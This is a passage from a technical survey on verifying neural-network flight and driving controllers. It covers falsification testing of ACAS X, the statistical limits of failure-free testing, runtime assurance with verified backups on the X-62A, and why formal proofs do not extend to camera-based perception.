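Lee and colleagues applied this to prototypes of ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration supplied as compiled programs. These prototypes did not use neural networks, but the method does not depend on what is inside the program. The agent controlled only the seeds of the simulator's random-number generators. Replaying the same seeds recreates the same encounter, so the agent could go back to any point and try a different continuation. It used most of its runs on continuations that had scored well, but also explored some that it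 had tried less often.

The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft, while random testing with the same computing time found none. In several cases, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds between an advisory and the pilot's response, so a pilot told to climb started from below the other aircraft. With three aircraft, the search found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. In some of these, all three received conflicting messages from the others and ended up following the same climb rate. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

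Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side to find encounters in which only one of them failed. They searched from 2,700 starting situations for each kind of failure and found 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed and 39 on which only TCAS failed. In some of the ACAS X failures, TCAS avoided the collision by warning the pilots earlier. ACAS X waits longer in order to reduce unnecessary alerts, so engineers have to weigh these rare failures against more frequent nuisance alarms.

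The encounters began in situations likely to lead to a collision, and the agent then steered them toward one, so the figure of 18 in 100 is not a failure rate. The simulated sensors had no noise, and the pilots always complied after a fixed delay. The simulator also left out the early traffic alerts that would make some of the sudden manoeuvres less likely. For the other 82 encounters, the search could not establish whether a near collision was impossible or just hard to find.

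### Choosing tests for a learning flight controller

In *Hybrid Decompositional Verification for Discovering Failures in Adaptive Flight Control Systems* (2010), Thompson, Davies and Gundy-Burlet tested a research model of the controller behind NASA's learning F-15. They varied 11 settings, eight in the conventional controller and three that controlled learning, and divided each setting's range into five parts. Testing every combination would have taken almost 49 million runs. They instead chose 487 runs that covered every combination of parts for any three settings.

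Just over half of the runs failed by producing "not a number", the result a computer gives for undefined operations such as infinity divided by infinity. A program that searches for patterns in test results linked the failures to one roll gain. More than 90 percent of runs with this gain above 0.54 failed, but some runs failed in every part of its range.

Thompson and colleagues then tried a model checker, a program that systematically explores the states software can enter, but it ran out of memory on the full simulation. When they removed the neural networks and repeated the earlier tests, the failures disappeared. Because of this and the link to the roll gain, they suspected the roll network, so they recorded its inputs just before a failure and ran the checker on only that network's code. The checker traced the failure to an exponential function with no limit on its input, so the result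 could become too large to store, as e⁷¹⁰ is in 64-bit arithmetic, for example. Limiting the input removed the failures.

A stability proof would not have revealed this bug because it assumes exact arithmetic. However, every run lasted ten seconds and used the same pilot manoeuvre, so the tests provide very little evidence of how the controller behaves after an hour of learning.

### What failure-free tests show

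If each run independently fails with probability p, the probability that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives

n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

After 1,000 runs without a failure, engineers can claim with 95 percent confidence that the probability of failure per run is below 0.3 percent. The car controller that passed 1,000 simulated runs but failed its reachability check could have had a 1 in 400 chance of crashing on each run and still had an 8 percent chance of passing all 1,000. If one run fails, engineers need more runs, about 4.7/p in total, to claim with the same confidence that the failure probability is below p.

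*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) builds this kind of test into training. The program trains a controller, tests it on random scenarios, and adds any failures to the training set. If a test finds no failures, the program enlarges the region of starting states and continues. The final regions were 6 times as large as a mathematically certified region for a cart-pole and 224 times as large for a quadrotor. However, the statistical guarantee only limits how often failures occur over a fixed time, while the mathematical one rules them out under its modelling assumptions.

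Repeated testing makes it more likely that a bad controller will pass. A controller that is just bad enough to reject has a 5 percent chance of passing one test. If engineers test 20 such controllers, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent, so they need a stricter test or a correction for the number of attempts.

For a failure rate of one per billion flight hours, a level often required of critical aircraft systems, 3/p is three billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years. A thousand computers running at 100 times real time could simulate that many hours in about three and a half years, but the result would apply only to the simulated aircraft.

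### Butler and Finelli's argument

Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no practical amount of testing can establish the low failure rates that life-critical systems require. Their example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy until it failed would take about 1.1 million years on average. With 10,000 copies under test, the first failure would still take about 114 years.

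They also considered predicting reliability from how quickly it improves as programmers fix bugs. For one program, the trend suggested that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years, even if the trend continued that far.

How much redundancy reduces the risk of system failure depends on whether the redundant programs fail independently. Suppose three separately written programs vote on each command, and each fails once in a million executions. If they fail independently, two fail together about three times in a trillion executions. At one execution per second, the probability of system failure is then about 1 in 100 million per hour. Without independence, it could be as high as 1 in 100 per hour.

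Butler and Finelli point out that showing that redundant versions of a program fail independently would take an impractical amount of testing. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Three neural networks trained on the same data would probably share even more faults, since all three would lack training on any situation missing from the data. Redundancy can still make a system safer, but engineers cannot calculate the system's failure rate by multiplying the failure rates of its redundant parts.

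The argument is weaker for slow controllers. A drug pump that chooses a dose every 12 hours needs about 250 million failure-free decisions to support a rate of one failure per billion hours. At a tenth of a second per test, one computer could run them all in about 290 days. This assumes that each decision can be tested independently, with starting conditions that match real use. Butler and Finelli do not count such slow systems as real-time.

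### Importance sampling and prior evidence

Importance sampling makes rare failures common in the simulation and then corrects for the change. Engineers draw disturbances from a distribution that produces many failures and multiply each failure by a weight:

weight = real probability density / sampling density.

Suppose gust strength follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the controller fails whenever the gust exceeds 6. This happens about once in a billion draws. If engineers centre the sampling curve on 6 instead, half the runs fail, and a failure at strength z gets the weight e^(18 − 6z). They can then estimate the failure probability to within about 5 percent with 10,000 runs, whereas ordinary random testing would need more than a trillion.

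But the method can give a precise but wrong answer if engineers do not know all the ways the controller fails. If it also fails for gusts below −5.5, the true failure probability is 20 times higher, yet samples from the shifted curve would almost never include such a gust. The estimate also depends on the far tail of the gust model. If the standard deviation of real gusts is only 10 percent larger, a gust above 6 becomes about 25 times as likely. Engineers would need an enormous number of measurements to rule out an error that small in the tail.

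Prior evidence, such as a proof or a long record with a similar system, can also support a stronger claim than testing alone. Suppose engineers are 90 percent sure that a controller has no dangerous fault, and run it for 10,000 hours without a failure. If the suspected fault would cause a failure about once every 1,000 hours, they can be more than 99.9 percent sure that it is absent. If it would cause one every 10 million hours, their confidence barely rises above 90 percent. For very rare failures, almost all the confidence comes from prior evidence. Littlewood likewise concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that engineers can scientifically justify only "relatively modest" reliability claims.

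### Controllers whose weights depend on the flight

An adaptive controller is harder to test because its weights depend on what has happened during the flight. Two aircraft in the same position at the same speed can respond differently because one flew through turbulence an hour earlier. In the parameter-drift example, the loop became unstable only after nearly two hours, so ten-second tests from the initial weights would have missed the failure no matter how many were run.

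Engineers therefore have to test whole flights and count each one as a single trial in the 3/p calculation. They cannot test every possible flight, because choosing one of ten manoeuvres each minute gives 10⁶⁰ different sequences in an hour. Butler and Finelli note that engineers need more testing when the probability of failure changes during a mission than when it stays constant.

If projection keeps the weights within known limits, a falsifier can search over the starting weights as well as the starting state. Short runs can then reveal failures that would otherwise appear only after hours of learning. Some of the weights the falsifier finds may be impossible to reach in a real flight, so engineers still have to look for a flight that produces them.

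### The gap between simulator and plant

A controller can pass every simulated test and fail on the real machine because the simulator is slightly wrong. Suppose the example plant x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) is controlled with a gain of 1.9. In simulation, each step multiplies the state by −0.9, so the state slowly settles. If the real actuator is 10 percent stronger than the model, each step multiplies the state by −1.09 and the loop is unstable. A search over starting states alone would never find this failure, but a falsifier that could also vary the actuator's strength by 10 percent would find it at once.

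Engineers can treat other uncertain quantities, such as mass, friction, delay and sensor noise, in the same way. They have to take the ranges from measurements of the real plant, because ranges that are too wide produce simulated failures that could never occur on it. Varying these quantities does not help with effects that the simulator leaves out. Where possible, engineers should replay simulated failures on the real machine and feed recorded commands from the machine into the simulator to see where the two diverge.

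Curcio and colleagues tested their controllers on a real cart-pole and a real quadrotor, both in normal conditions and with strong disturbances. Their controllers outperformed the alternatives. Those from the end of training had larger verified regions and transferred better to the hardware than those from the first stage, which suggests the size of the verified region is a useful sign of whether a controller is ready for hardware. The results are much weaker evidence about airliners, because laboratory machines are easier to model and engineers can let them fail.

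Hardware-in-the-loop testing removes some of the gap between simulation and the real system by using the real computer and sometimes real actuators, but the tests run only in real time. If one rig ran continuously for a year without a failure, the result would support a claim of a failure rate no lower than about one in 2,900 hours.

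## Limiting the network with a verified backup

Engineers can also supervise an unverified network while it runs. In runtime assurance, a monitor checks each command against the current state, and a simpler backup controller takes over before the plant reaches a state from which the backup could not recover. The safety proof covers the monitor, the switching rule and the backup. It makes no assumption about the network, so engineers can retrain or replace the network without redoing the proof. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that the proof also gets no harder as the network grows.

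### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design is Simplex, which Lui Sha set out in a 2001 paper. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Sha illustrated the idea with sorting. A fast, unverified program sorts a list, and a short check tests whether the list is in order. If it isn't, a slow, verified program sorts it again, so the final list is in order either way.

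A physical plant is less forgiving, because the backup cannot go back to the original state and start again. Simplex therefore has to switch while the backup can still recover. Let S be an invariant set under the backup that contains no unsafe state. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the rule for each step:

- predict the next state under the network's command
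- if that state is in S, pass the command on unchanged
- otherwise, send the backup's command

If the plant starts in S, it stays there. The monitor passes on the network's command only when the next state is in S, and the backup's command keeps the state in S by definition.

Suppose a car approaches an obstacle at speed v, and its backup brakes at 5 metres per second squared after a delay of half a second. The distance d to the obstacle must satisfy

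d ≥ 0.5v + v²/10.

At 20 metres per second, the car travels 10 metres during the delay and 40 metres while braking, so the switch must come at least 50 metres before the obstacle. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car covers 2 metres between checks. The monitor must therefore switch if the car is 51 metres away, because the next check would come at 49 metres. The formula also assumes that the speed stays constant during the delay. If the network's last command accelerates the car at 2 metres per second squared until the brakes respond, the car needs just over 54 metres to stop.

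For the car, S has a simple formula. For an aircraft, engineers often cannot find one, so the monitor simulates the backup from the predicted state. It checks that the simulated path breaks no limit and ends in a small set of states already known to be safe, such as a car at rest or an aeroplane circling at a fixed height. Hobbs and colleagues note that this works for more complicated plants but needs an accurate forecast, and that longer forecasts are more sensitive to noise.

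The designer also has to decide when to return control to the network. If the network regains control as soon as the state is safely inside S, it may drive the state straight back to the edge, and the two controllers can alternate rapidly. A latched design keeps the backup in control until the plant meets a release condition. This prevents rapid switching but leaves the network out of use for longer.

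The standards body ASTM International set out this arrangement for aviation in its practice F3269, published for unmanned aircraft in 2017 and extended to aircraft more generally in 2021. The practice pairs a complex function, such as a neural network, with a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions that can take over. Engineers must assure the monitor, switch and recovery functions to the level the hazard requires. F3269 specifies the architecture and what engineers have to show, but they still have to work out S for their own aircraft.

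### Changing the command as little as possible

A Simplex switch throws away the network's whole command even when a small correction would be enough. A command filter makes only the correction. Take the running example, x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), with the new requirement that x never exceeds 1. The barrier function is h(x) = 1 − x, and a cautious rule lets each step use up at most half of the remaining margin:

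u ≤ 0.5(1 − x)

At x = 0.9, the rule allows a step of at most 0.05. If the network outputs 0.3, the filter reduces it to 0.05. If the network outputs −0.45, the filter leaves it unchanged. If the state starts at zero and the network outputs 0.3 at every step, the state moves to 0.3, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, and keeps approaching 1 without crossing it.

With several commands and several limits, the filter solves an optimisation problem at every step:

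minimise |u − u_network|²

subject to dhᵢ/dt ≥ −c·hᵢ(x) for every barrier function hᵢ, and u within the actuator limits.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) uses this form for a planned flight test in which a neural network would fly a wingman aircraft into formation. When the command enters the plant's equations linearly, the optimization problem is a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly and reliably.

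The filter's optimization problem sometimes has no solution. The distance d alone, which already failed as a barrier function for the car, gives a condition that does not contain the acceleration command, so no command can satisfy it if the car is too fast. Two barrier functions that are each sound can also conflict. One for the vehicle ahead might require braking of at least 4 metres per second squared, while another, for a truck close behind, allows at most 2. Engineers can let the solver violate a constraint at a penalty, which keeps the filter running but means that safety is no longer guaranteed.

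A better remedy is to define the safe set through one backup manoeuvre that respects every limit at once. The backup's own command then always keeps the plant in the set. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, did this for the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test experimental controllers. Their program simulates a level 180-degree turn from the current state, finds the smallest margin h to any limit along the way, and blends two commands:

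command = (1 − λ)·(pilot's command) + λ·(backup's command), with λ = e^(−βh)

With β = 1, the backup's share λ is 5 percent at a margin of 3, 37 percent at a margin of 1, and 100 percent at a margin of zero. Unlike the quadratic program, blending does not require calculating how h changes with each of the aircraft's eight state variables. However, λ depends only on the margin, so near a limit the blend also weakens commands that would move the aircraft away from that limit.

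### Flights under supervision

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which entered service in 2014, supervises a human pilot in this way. It predicts the aircraft's path over the terrain and, if a crash is imminent, rolls the wings level and pulls up. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues describe how a student pilot passed out in a turn of nearly 9 g in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor called three times for the student to recover. The system pulled the aircraft out less than 3,000 feet above the ground, about three seconds from impact at the average speed of the dive. This is strong evidence that a monitor and a backup can work on an operational aircraft, although the controller they overrode was a person.

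Neural networks first flew the X-62A in December 2022. According to Edwards AFB's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*, agents from two military research programmes made 12 flights that month against simulated opponents. One of the programmes, DARPA's Air Combat Evolution, later flew its agents against a crewed F-16. DefenseScoop (2024) reports that this programme made 21 flights in total between December 2022 and September 2023, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* places all 21 before the dogfights with the F-16.

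The X-62A's simulation system confines experiments to a smaller flight envelope than the F-16's. If an experiment crosses a limit, safety trips disconnect the experimental controller and restore the normal F-16 flying qualities. A safety pilot can also take over at any time. Hobbs and colleagues class the trips as a switching form of runtime assurance. In effect, the trips make the X-62A a Simplex system with the ordinary F-16 as its backup. The developers also had to teach the agents the airframe's structural limits before live flight, because the earlier simulated dogfights had ignored them.

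The arrangement let engineers swap algorithms aboard the aircraft in minutes and fly updated agents within hours of collecting data. Edwards AFB reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights. Verifying each new agent from scratch would have been impractical at that pace.

An official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the pilots aboard never had to take control from the agents during the flights before the dogfights. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems in the first flights, though it found differences from simulation. Even if all 21 flights had used the same agent under the same conditions, having no takeovers would show with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about 13 percent of such flights need one. The agents kept changing, so the flights provide even weaker evidence about any one of them. A human backup also had little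 time to react in the dogfights, where the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, a speed that covers that distance in just over a second.

Singletary and colleagues flew their blending filter in September 2024. In 14 tests over five flights, a pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and load. The aircraft stayed above its floor of 18,700 feet, below its ceiling of 22,700 feet and inside its geofence, but it briefly exceeded the load limit by a fraction of a g. The simplified model had treated the aircraft's response as a plain lag, but the real response overshot. The aircraft also bobbed up and down near an altitude limit as the backup's share of the command rose and fell. The filter began to intervene well before the aircraft reached the floor. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the bobbing by giving the pilot less control near the limits,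 but chose not to.

These flights tested the filter without a neural network controller. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) applied a related filter to a neural controller trained by trial and error, but only in a simulation of the X-62A based on flight data.

Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that in April 2026 an agent on the X-62A used live infrared data to intercept another aircraft, while a parallel programme tested safety rules that hold autonomous aircraft within set limits. Lockheed Martin's own count, in *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026), is 27 intercepts in eight flights. In July DARPA (2026) announced that an agent was flying a standard F-16 converted for such tests. Three and a half years after the first X-62A flights, the final safeguard is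 still a pilot in the cockpit who can take back control with a switch.

### Checking a learned certificate during operation

Runtime assurance can also help when engineers have a learned barrier function but cannot verify it everywhere. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes a monitor that checks the function only in the region the plant could enter next. At each step, the monitor over-approximates the states the plant can reach within a chosen time under any command the actuators allow. If this region touches an unsafe state, the monitor searches for the barrier's edge and checks the barrier conditions in the linear pieces of the network around it. If a check fails, the monitor issues a warning, and the backup can take over. The monitor needs a plant model and the limits on the commands, but not the controller.

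The lookahead has to cover the time the backup needs plus two monitoring intervals, because the plant keeps moving while the check runs. The braking car takes 4.5 seconds to stop, including the delay, so a monitor that runs every tenth of a second would need a lookahead of 4.7 seconds.

Henzinger and colleagues tested the method on a simulated satellite approaching another, with six state variables and a new command every tenth of a second. An offline verifier ran for two hours on one barrier network, with eight layers of 16 neurons, without reaching an answer, but the monitor found violations in the same network during simulated runs. The monitor needed less than 16 milliseconds per step on average for every network tested when looking up to 20 seconds ahead. The guarantee, however, requires every check to finish on time, which cannot be established from an average. Henzinger and colleagues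 acknowledge that checks can take longer near the barrier's edge, where a late answer does the most harm.

Looking further ahead also produces more warnings. On a larger network that the offline verifier had already rejected, the monitor raised a warning in 5 of 323 runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead and in 181 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. A warning means that the certificate fails somewhere in the computed region, which includes states the system might never reach. If every warning triggered the backup, looking 20 seconds ahead would make it take over in more than half the runs, perhaps often unnecessarily.

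### Where the protection can fail

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the monitor's state estimate and its model of the plant. If the sensor overstates the distance to the obstacle by 5 metres, the monitor switches at 45 metres instead of 50, and the car hits the obstacle at about 7 metres per second. If the distance is right but a wet road reduces braking to 3 metres per second squared, the car hits the obstacle at 12.6 metres per second. Filters have the same weakness. In the example with the limit at 1, an unmodelled push of 0.1 at every step lets the state approach 1.2. Tightening the rule to u ≤ 0.5(1 − x) − 0.1 restores the limit, but at x = 0.9 the filter must then push the state back by at least 0.05. A monitor that gets its state from a camera is also subject to the errors of the program that interprets the image.

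Hobbs, Mote and colleagues warn that runtime assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the network. Suppose the network gives a dangerous command once every 100 hours. To keep accidents below one per billion hours, the monitor and backup must fail on fewer than one in 10 million of those commands. This calculation also assumes that their failures are independent of the network's, but heavy rain could cause the network to give a dangerous command and blind the monitor's sensor at the same moment.

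Extra caution reduces performance. If engineers always assume the wet-road braking of 3 metres per second squared, the car may approach an obstacle 30 metres away at no more than 12 metres per second, compared with 15 if they assume 5. On a dry road, any switch to the backup at a speed between those two is unnecessary. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) address this in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* with a design that chooses among several backup controllers during operation and builds a safe region to suit the current conditions. The design stayed safe under injected faults while supervising a controller trained to imitate demonstrations. A larger safe region lets that controller operate more of the time.

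Some plants have no simple backup that is safe. A car can usually stop, but an aeroplane can circle only until its fuel runs out. A drug pump that stops can no longer give an overdose, but it leaves the patient untreated. The backup then has to do a simplified version of the whole job, and verifying it may be almost as hard as verifying the original controller.

Damage can also invalidate the backup's proof, which normally assumes a healthy aircraft. If the tail jams, the aircraft may no longer be able to perform a pull-up that the monitor relies on. Switching from a network that has adapted to the damage to a conventional controller that has not could also make matters worse. A monitor that simulates the backup can use an updated model, which Hobbs, Mote and colleagues count as an advantage. But that model must come from measurements made after the damage, so the proof again depends on learning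 in flight. NASA's learning F-15 needed about four seconds to get its first valid estimate of one important derivative, longer than the roughly three seconds the F-16 had left in its 2016 dive.

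## Why the proofs do not carry over to camera images

The proofs so far assume that the controller, or the monitor supervising it, receives the plant's state as a few measured numbers. An aircraft that steers along a runway by camera receives an image instead, and a perception network has to estimate from it how far the aircraft is from the centreline. Let x be that distance, and let ξ stand for everything else that affects the picture, such as light, weather, tyre marks and dirt on the lens. The camera produces the image h(x, ξ), the network p turns the image into an estimate, and engineers would like to prove

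|p(h(x, ξ)) − x| ≤ e for every x in the range and every ξ that can occur.

Verifiers cannot handle this inequality the way they handle similar ones, because they need a formula for h and a set of values for ξ, and nobody has either. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) states that a camera has no closed-form description, meaning no equation gives the image from the state and the surroundings.

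### The missing input set

A verifier cannot compute with a description such as "every image of a runway seen from two metres left of centre". A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and no list of limits on those numbers picks out the images that show a runway from that position. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) identified this as an obstacle, and three years later *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* still reported no known established way to model the range of real images mathematically.

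Most verification of image networks therefore proves a different property, called local robustness. Engineers take one photograph with a known correct answer and scale its pixel values so that 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. They then prove that the network gives the same answer for every image in which each pixel value is within ε of the corresponding value in the photograph. These images form a box, which is the kind of input set that verifiers accept.

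The box leaves out images that it ought to contain. If a white marking meets dark asphalt along a vertical edge that runs the full height of the picture, and the aircraft moves sideways just enough to shift the edge by one pixel, 224 pixels change from 0 to 1, although the scene is almost the same. To include the shifted image, ε has to be 1, and a box with ε = 1 contains every possible image. Using Euclidean distance, which combines all the changes instead of taking the largest, doesn't solve the problem. The shifted image is about 26 units from the original, while an image in which every value changes by 8/255, about 3 percent of the brightness range, is 12 units away. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, attribute the mismatch to the low-dimensional structure of real visual changes. A few numbers can describe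 a camera movement even though it alters thousands of pixels together.

The box can also contain images with a different correct answer. In thick fog, a vehicle on the runway may differ from its background by only 3 percent of the brightness range. With ε = 8/255, the box around that image contains an image of the empty runway, and local robustness requires the network to report a vehicle in both.

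*Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai and colleagues) also defines a global version of robustness, which requires similar outputs for every pair of images that are close together. If "similar" means the same class, only a network that assigns every image to one class can meet this requirement, because a chain of small changes leads from any image to any other. A network that outputs a numerical estimate can meet it, but the requirement limits only how fast the estimate changes, not how wrong it is. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found no consensus on what robustness to deliberately altered inputs should mean.

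### Whether perception can have a specification

Seshia and colleagues argue that when a network imitates human perception, a formal specification of its task is very hard to write, if not impossible. The system around the network is easier to specify. For an automatic braking system, they require that

whenever the car is moving, its distance to every object exceeds Δ.

A safety requirement for the whole system doesn't determine what the network should output for a given image. Engineers can work backwards from the requirement to find the perception errors that matter, since a missed pedestrian ten metres ahead is more dangerous than a mislabelled tree. Seshia and colleagues derived constraints on a network's inputs this way, but they describe them as guidance on where to search for failures, not as a specification of the network. *Certified Control* (2021) gives a reason to expect this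 difficulty, which is that engineers use machine learning for perception precisely because they have no short, explicit description of the correct output for each input.

Several groups reply that a partial or indirect specification is enough. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) proposes taking requirements from the control task. For example, an object should not vanish between frames, and a change in lighting should not change the network's answer. Such rules can expose faults, but a network that always reports "two metres left" satisfies both. The available tools also don't suit these rules well. Tools built for control systems handle behaviour over time but not large image networks, and image-network verifiers do not cover behaviour over time.

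*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) uses a second network as part of the specification. To check how a car responds to stop signs, engineers train a separate network to recognise them, then prove that the car's network responds correctly whenever the separate one detects a sign. The paper suggests that regulators, or testing bodies such as Germany's TÜV, could supply these reference networks. The proof does not cover signs that the reference network misses, and the car's network will probably miss many of the same ones if both were trained on similar photographs.

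In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019), Cheng, Huang and colleagues studied an Audi network that picks a car's next waypoint and direction. They trained an extra classifier, attached near the network's output, to recognise a chosen property of the scene. The classifier replaces a description of that property in pixels, but like any learned classifier, it can misjudge a scene.

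A simulator can also define the input set. *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) states properties over every scene that a simulator could generate, far more than any test set contains. *Generate and Verify* (2020) uses a learned image generator in place of the simulator. Seshia and colleagues also propose a property of this type, semantic robustness, which requires the network to give similar outputs for images rendered from scenes with similar roads, vehicles and pedestrians. They add that much work remains on how to describe and render scenes.

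All these replies let a verifier prove something, but only about images that a second network recognises or a program draws. The plant's equations are imperfect too, but engineers can measure that error and allow for it in the proof. To do the same for images, they would need a useful measure of the distance between drawn and real images, and the shifted edge shows that the common measures work poorly. Seshia and colleagues are therefore right about a direct specification, although indirect ones can still reveal particular faults.

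### From five inputs to 150,528

VGG16, a widely used image classifier, has 150,528 inputs and 138 million parameters, while an ACAS Xu network has five inputs and about 13,000 parameters. Some steps of the methods depend on the number of inputs and others on the size of the network.

Splitting the input box produces a number of pieces that grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Halving each input's range a single time gives 32 pieces for ACAS Xu, but for VGG16 the number of pieces has more than 45,000 digits. Methods that divide the input space into a grid of cells fail for the same reason.

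Small changes also add up when a network has many inputs. Suppose an output gives every input a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and each input can change by 1/255. With five inputs, the output changes by at most 0.0002. With 150,528 inputs, it can change by 5.9 if every change pushes it in the same direction. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and would typically move the output by about 0.015. A network can therefore pass every test with random noise and still fail on a chosen pattern that is just as faint.

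The amount of computation in bound propagation depends mainly on the size of the network. A larger network requires more backward passes, and each pass takes longer, so doubling the numbers of neurons and weights can roughly quadruple the computation. The number of unstable neurons depends on both the network and the input box. If the box is very small, most neurons are stable even in a large network.

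All the extra difficulty in verifying a camera-based controller comes from the network and its inputs. The plant's equations are no harder, because the aircraft still has the same few state variables.

### What the 2026 competition proved about images

Ladner and colleagues report several image benchmarks. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Allowed change | Proved | Violated | Tasks |
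|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection (reduced YOLOv2) | 8,112 | size not given | 66 | 0 | 72 |
| VGG16 classifier | 150,528 | 1 to 150,528 inputs, size not given | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Indoor objects, moving camera | 5,376 | about 0.01 mm or 0.00025 degrees | 93 | 6 | 100 |
| Vision transformers | 3,072 | 1/255 per value | 123 | 0 | 200 |
| Hard tasks for robustly trained classifiers | 3,072 or more | 1/255 to 8/255 per value | 27 | 11 | 60 |
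| Traffic signs | 2,700 to 12,288 | 1 to 15 brightness levels | 0 | 36 | 45 |
| Collins Aerospace | 1.2 million | not described | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The object-detection network takes images of 52 by 52 pixels and proposes five boxes in each of 169 grid cells. The property holds if, under every allowed change to the image, at least one box still identifies the same object with enough confidence. It allows any number of false detections elsewhere, so a network that makes a car brake for objects that aren't there could satisfy it.

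The VGG16 result shows that tools can verify a network with about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, if the input set is small. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) also notes that over-approximation has let tools verify larger networks, but that safety is still hard to define in terms of images. Network size is therefore a lesser obstacle than defining safety, as long as the proofs only need to cover small input sets.

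The moving-camera benchmark is the closest to a controller's operating conditions. The verifier receives the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes during the movement and has to allow for every combination of pixel values within those ranges. When a sharp edge crosses a pixel, that pixel's range covers almost everything from dark to bright, which probably explains why the movements are so small. Covering one metre of movement toward an object would take about 50,000 such proofs for one scene under one lighting condition.

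Engineers can't cover the space of images with small boxes either. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels and ε = 1/255, one box covers about one part in 10⁶⁴⁶⁸ of that space. Most of the space is noise, but excluding it would require the description of real images that engineers lack.

Training a classifier to withstand larger changes to an image also makes it less accurate. One classifier trained to withstand changes of 2/255 on small photographs was right on 83.5 percent of unaltered test images, and α,β-CROWN proved that for 66.0 percent it stays right under every allowed change. When the same design was trained for changes of 8/255, still far smaller than those caused by fog or a low sun, the figures fell to 57.2 and 35.5 percent.

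Test accuracy revealed little about the worst case in the traffic-sign benchmark. The three networks had accuracies between 81.5 and 96.5 percent on German signs, yet α,β-CROWN found misread images in 36 of the 45 tasks, and no tool proved any of the other nine. In the Collins Aerospace benchmark, which had the largest images, four tools found violations of all six properties. Image size is less of an obstacle to finding a violation than to proving a property, because the search needs only one bad image and doesn't have to cover the whole box of allowed inputs.

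### A control proof that depends on perception

Suppose somebody could guarantee that the position estimate is never wrong by more than e. The control proof would then be easy. In the running example, the command becomes u = −0.5·(x + error), so

x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t) − 0.5·error, and |x(t+1)| ≤ 0.5·|x(t)| + 0.5e.

Applying the inequality repeatedly shows that the state converges to within e of the target. With e = 0.5 and a starting distance of 8, the successive upper bounds on the distance are 4.25, 2.38, 1.44 and so on, approaching 0.5. The proof is valid only if e holds for every image the camera takes during operation, and nobody can supply such an e for real images.

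The average error on a test set puts almost no limit on the worst error. If 999 estimates are wrong by 5 centimetres and one is wrong by 50 metres, the average error is 10 centimetres. At 30 frames a second, one bad estimate in a thousand is a bad estimate about every 33 seconds. In the running example, a single 50-metre error moves the state by 25 metres in one step.

Errors in successive camera frames are not independent, because a shadow that hides an obstacle in one frame usually still hides it in the next. If they were independent, occasional errors would probably do no harm, since a heavy vehicle hardly responds to one bad frame. Suppose a detector running at 30 frames per second misses an obstacle in 1 percent of frames. With independent misses, the probability of missing it in every frame of a given second would be 10⁻⁶⁰. If instead 95 percent of misses are followed by another miss,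 the detector still misses 1 percent of frames overall, but it misses the obstacle for a second or longer about once every five minutes.

Averaging the estimates from 30 frames cuts independent errors to less than a fifth of their size, but it does not reduce an error that all 30 share. In the running example, a constant error of 0.5 keeps the state 0.5 away from the target indefinitely. An error can also push the aircraft off the centreline, so that later images show the runway from positions that may rarely appear in the training photographs.

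As with adaptive controllers, tests should therefore treat each whole run as one sample. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) does so in closed-loop tests of vision-based driving. Each run lasts 200 steps at 30 frames a second, or less than seven seconds. Statistical comparisons between two models use matched runs on the same routes.

### Weather, dirt and altered scenes

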